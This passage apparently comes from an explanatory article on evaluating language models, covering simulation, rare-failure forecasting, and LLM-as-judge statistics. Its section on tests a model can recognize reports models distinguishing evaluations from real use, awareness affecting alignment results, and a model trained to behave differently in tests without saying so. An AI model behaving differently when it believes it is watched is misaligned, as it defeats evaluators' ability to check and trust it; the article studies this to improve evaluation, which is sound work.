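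Nubank then used simulation to choose among candidate agents and tested the chosen ones on live customers. One replacement model raised the share of customers who needed no human help by 8.8 percentage points, with no significant change in satisfaction. These trials show that the chosen candidates were good, but not that the simulation ranked the candidates correctly, because the rejected ones were never tested on customers.

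A test can also miss part of the input. In *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations* (2025), 800 ChatGPT and Gemini users asked the systems benchmark and other questions from their own accounts. The answers often differed markedly from those the same model gave without any user history. The questions were worded identically, but in the users' accounts the input also included whatever the system had stored about them.

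Real traffic can also rank models unfairly. Jin and Syrgkanis (2026), in *The Partial Testimony of Logs*, point out that users choose which model to use, and that their reasons may also affect their ratings. For example, the strongest model may get the lowest ratings if people bring it their hardest problems. They prove that a small experiment that assigns models at random, combined with replays of stored requests, is enough to recover the correct comparison. Ordinary logs can then reduce the noise.

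### Forecasting rare behaviours

Some failures are so rare that a test of ordinary size will probably miss them. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a replay of one million. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use the fact that a model's answers are random. A request that produces a safe answer today may have a small probability of producing a dangerous one, and this probability contains more information than a single answer. Their method has four steps:

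1. For each test request, estimate the probability p that the model's answer shows the behaviour.
2. Convert p to the score −log(−log p), which rises with p.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line that relates the score to the logarithm of the share of requests that reach it.
4. Extend the line to the share of interest, such as one request in 100,000.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, as did the distributions for the desert temperatures. Suppose that one request in 100 has a p of at least 10⁻⁸ and one in 1,000 has a p of at least 10⁻⁶. The exponent has shrunk by a quarter, from −8 to −6, and if the line holds, each further tenfold increase in requests will shrink it by a quarter of its remaining size. The riskiest request in 100,000 would then have a p of about 10⁻³·⁴, or 1 in 2,400.

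Jones and colleagues generated requests for information on 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 of these requests to forecast the highest probability p among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average miss was a factor of about 50, compared with about 250 for a simpler method that fits a log-normal curve to all the test requests. If both figures for the new method cover the same forecasts, the other 28% missed by an average factor of at least 3,000, although most of these probabilities were tiny. The new method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method.

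The test and deployment requests came from the same generator, so the method extrapolated to a larger number of requests but not to different kinds. Jones and colleagues leave changes in the kind of request to later work and note that attackers may adapt their requests to the model. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports similar reliable forecasts from 30% of 7,725 requests to the other 70%, but the requests were 25 paraphrases each of 309 originals. If the split was random, a typical held-out request had about seven paraphrases in the 30% used for forecasting, much like a held-out map point with close neighbours in the training data.

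### Tests that a model can recognize

Reweighting test results assumes that a model responds to a request the same way in a test as in real use. Suppose its behaviour also depends on a hidden variable z, which is 1 if the model classifies the situation as real use and 0 if it classifies it as a test. The full input is then the request together with z. If the model always classifies correctly, every test has z = 0 and every real conversation has z = 1. Overlap then fails completely, however closely the test requests resemble real ones, and the importance weight for z = 1 would require dividing by zero. If the model misbehaves in 2% of real conversations but in no tests, every weighted average of the test results gives a misbehaviour rate of zero.

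Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, extends the argument to imperfect recognition. Let ε be the share of tests that trigger the behaviour seen in use, δ the share of real requests that trigger it, and L the increase in average loss when it occurs. Consider a safe model and an unsafe one that differ only on triggering requests. With m random tests, there is a chance of (1 − ε)^m that no test triggers the behaviour, and the two models then look identical. Any estimate of the loss in use must therefore have an expected error of at least

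(δL/4)(1 − ε)^m

for one of the two models. With ε = 1/10,000, δ = 1/2, L = 1 and 1,000 tests, the bound is 0.11, or 11 percentage points. A 95% chance of triggering the behaviour at least once would take about 30,000 tests.

Language models can often distinguish tests from real use. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts of its own work as one or the other. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts in each group of traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations. If this label determined behaviour, weighting 1,000 tests to match real traffic would leave an effective sample size of at most 12.

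*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that a simple classifier could partly separate test prompts from real ones using the internal activations of each of six models. This shows that the models represent the difference, but does not prove that they act on it. OpenAI states that awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of some alignment evaluations, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

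The direction of the bias is also uncertain. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) notes that a model may behave well because it is being tested, or badly because it concludes that a simulated action has no consequences. Reading the model's written reasoning may not resolve this uncertainty. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes a model that researchers trained to behave differently in tests without mentioning the test in its reasoning.

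Tests built from real conversations can restore some overlap. In the replays by Williams and colleagues, three measures of test recognition were within a factor of 2.6 of their values in real traffic. Coding agents are harder to test this way because their actions depend on files and network services, so the researchers had another model simulate the tools' responses. A detector then tried to pick the real transcript from pairs of one real and one simulated transcript. When the simulating model had aids such as the original conversation, the matching code and records of past tool responses, the detector chose the simulated transcript 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Without the aids, it did so 11.6% of the time.

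*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, notes that many of the most serious risks arise only in high-stakes tasks that people probably do not yet give to models. A model given such a task could reasonably infer from the task alone that it is being tested.

### A random sample of real requests

The simplest remedy for a shift in inputs is to draw real requests at random, have people grade the model's answers, and report the share that are correct. This needs no weights and no assumption about how the requests differ from the test questions. If the true accuracy is θ and the n graded cases are independent, the standard error is √(θ(1 − θ)/n). With 400 cases and 80% accuracy,

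√(0.8 × 0.2/400) = 0.02

or 2 percentage points, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 76% to 84%. Halving the standard error takes 1,600 cases. For an unreleased model, people can grade its replies to replayed requests, subject to the limits of the replay.

Ranking two models takes fewer cases if both answer the same requests. If exactly one of them is right on 10% of requests and their accuracies are nearly equal, the standard error of the difference in accuracy is 1.6 points with 400 shared requests, compared with 2.8 points if each model answers its own 400. A test of this size can still miss rare failures. If a certain failure appears in none of the 400 answers, its true rate could be as high as about 0.75% at the 95% level.

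Human grading is slow, so evaluators often ask another language model to act as judge. The judge can grade thousands of answers, but its errors may all point the same way. Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues proposed in 2023, uses a small human-graded sample to remove this bias. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, give its exact variance for right-or-wrong answers. Let p̂ be the share of answers that the judge accepts among n cases without human grades. Among m other cases, which both the judge and people grade, let b̂ be the share that the judge accepts minus the share that people accept. The estimate is

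θ̂ = p̂ − b̂

If the judge accepts a share p of all answers, then p̂ averages p and b̂ averages p − θ, so θ̂ averages θ. This holds for any judge and any sample size, if both samples are random draws from the same requests. The variance is

p(1 − p)/n + [d − (p − θ)²]/m

where d is the share of cases on which the judge and people disagree. More judge grades shrink only the first term.

The next table applies these results to an accuracy of 80%, with 400 human-graded cases and 10,000 graded by the judge alone. Judge A accepts 95% of correct answers and rejects 60% of wrong ones. Judge B grades both kinds correctly 80% of the time. Standard errors are in percentage points.

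| Estimate | Average, A | Standard error, A | Average, B | Standard error, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People only | 80% | 2.0 | 80% | 2.0 |
| Judge only | 84% | 0.4 | 68% | 0.5 |
| Judge, corrected | 80% | 1.8 | 80% | 2.2 |
| Judge, corrected and scaled | 80% | 1.6 | 80% | 1.7 |

Using either judge alone gives a precise but wrong answer. The correction removes the bias, but with judge B it leaves a larger standard error than ignoring the judge altogether. The last row avoids this by multiplying the judge's contribution by a factor λ:

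θ̂ = (human average) + λ × (judge's average on the 10,000 − judge's average on the 400)

The difference in brackets averages zero, so any λ fixed in advance leaves the estimate unbiased. With λ = 0, the estimate doesn't use the judge's grades. The best values of λ here are about 0.63 for judge A and 0.42 for judge B, which make the estimate from 400 human grades about as precise as one from 610 and 540 human grades alone, respectively. In practice the evaluator estimates λ from the same data, which can add a small bias.

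An older correction, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, estimates the true accuracy from the judge's measured error rates on correct and on wrong answers. Chen and colleagues prove that it has a greater large-sample variance than prediction-powered inference. In the example, its standard error would be about 2.7 points with judge A and 3.4 with judge B, larger than with the human grades alone.

The guarantee depends on how the evaluator chooses the cases for people to grade. If people grade only benchmark questions, or only conversations that drew complaints, b̂ measures the judge's bias on those cases, which may differ from its bias on ordinary requests. The same problem arises on sites where people vote between two models' answers, if the site uses earlier votes to decide which models to compare next. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most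 methods of this kind assume a fixed sampling scheme, and develops a version for ranking models when the choice of pairs depends on earlier votes.
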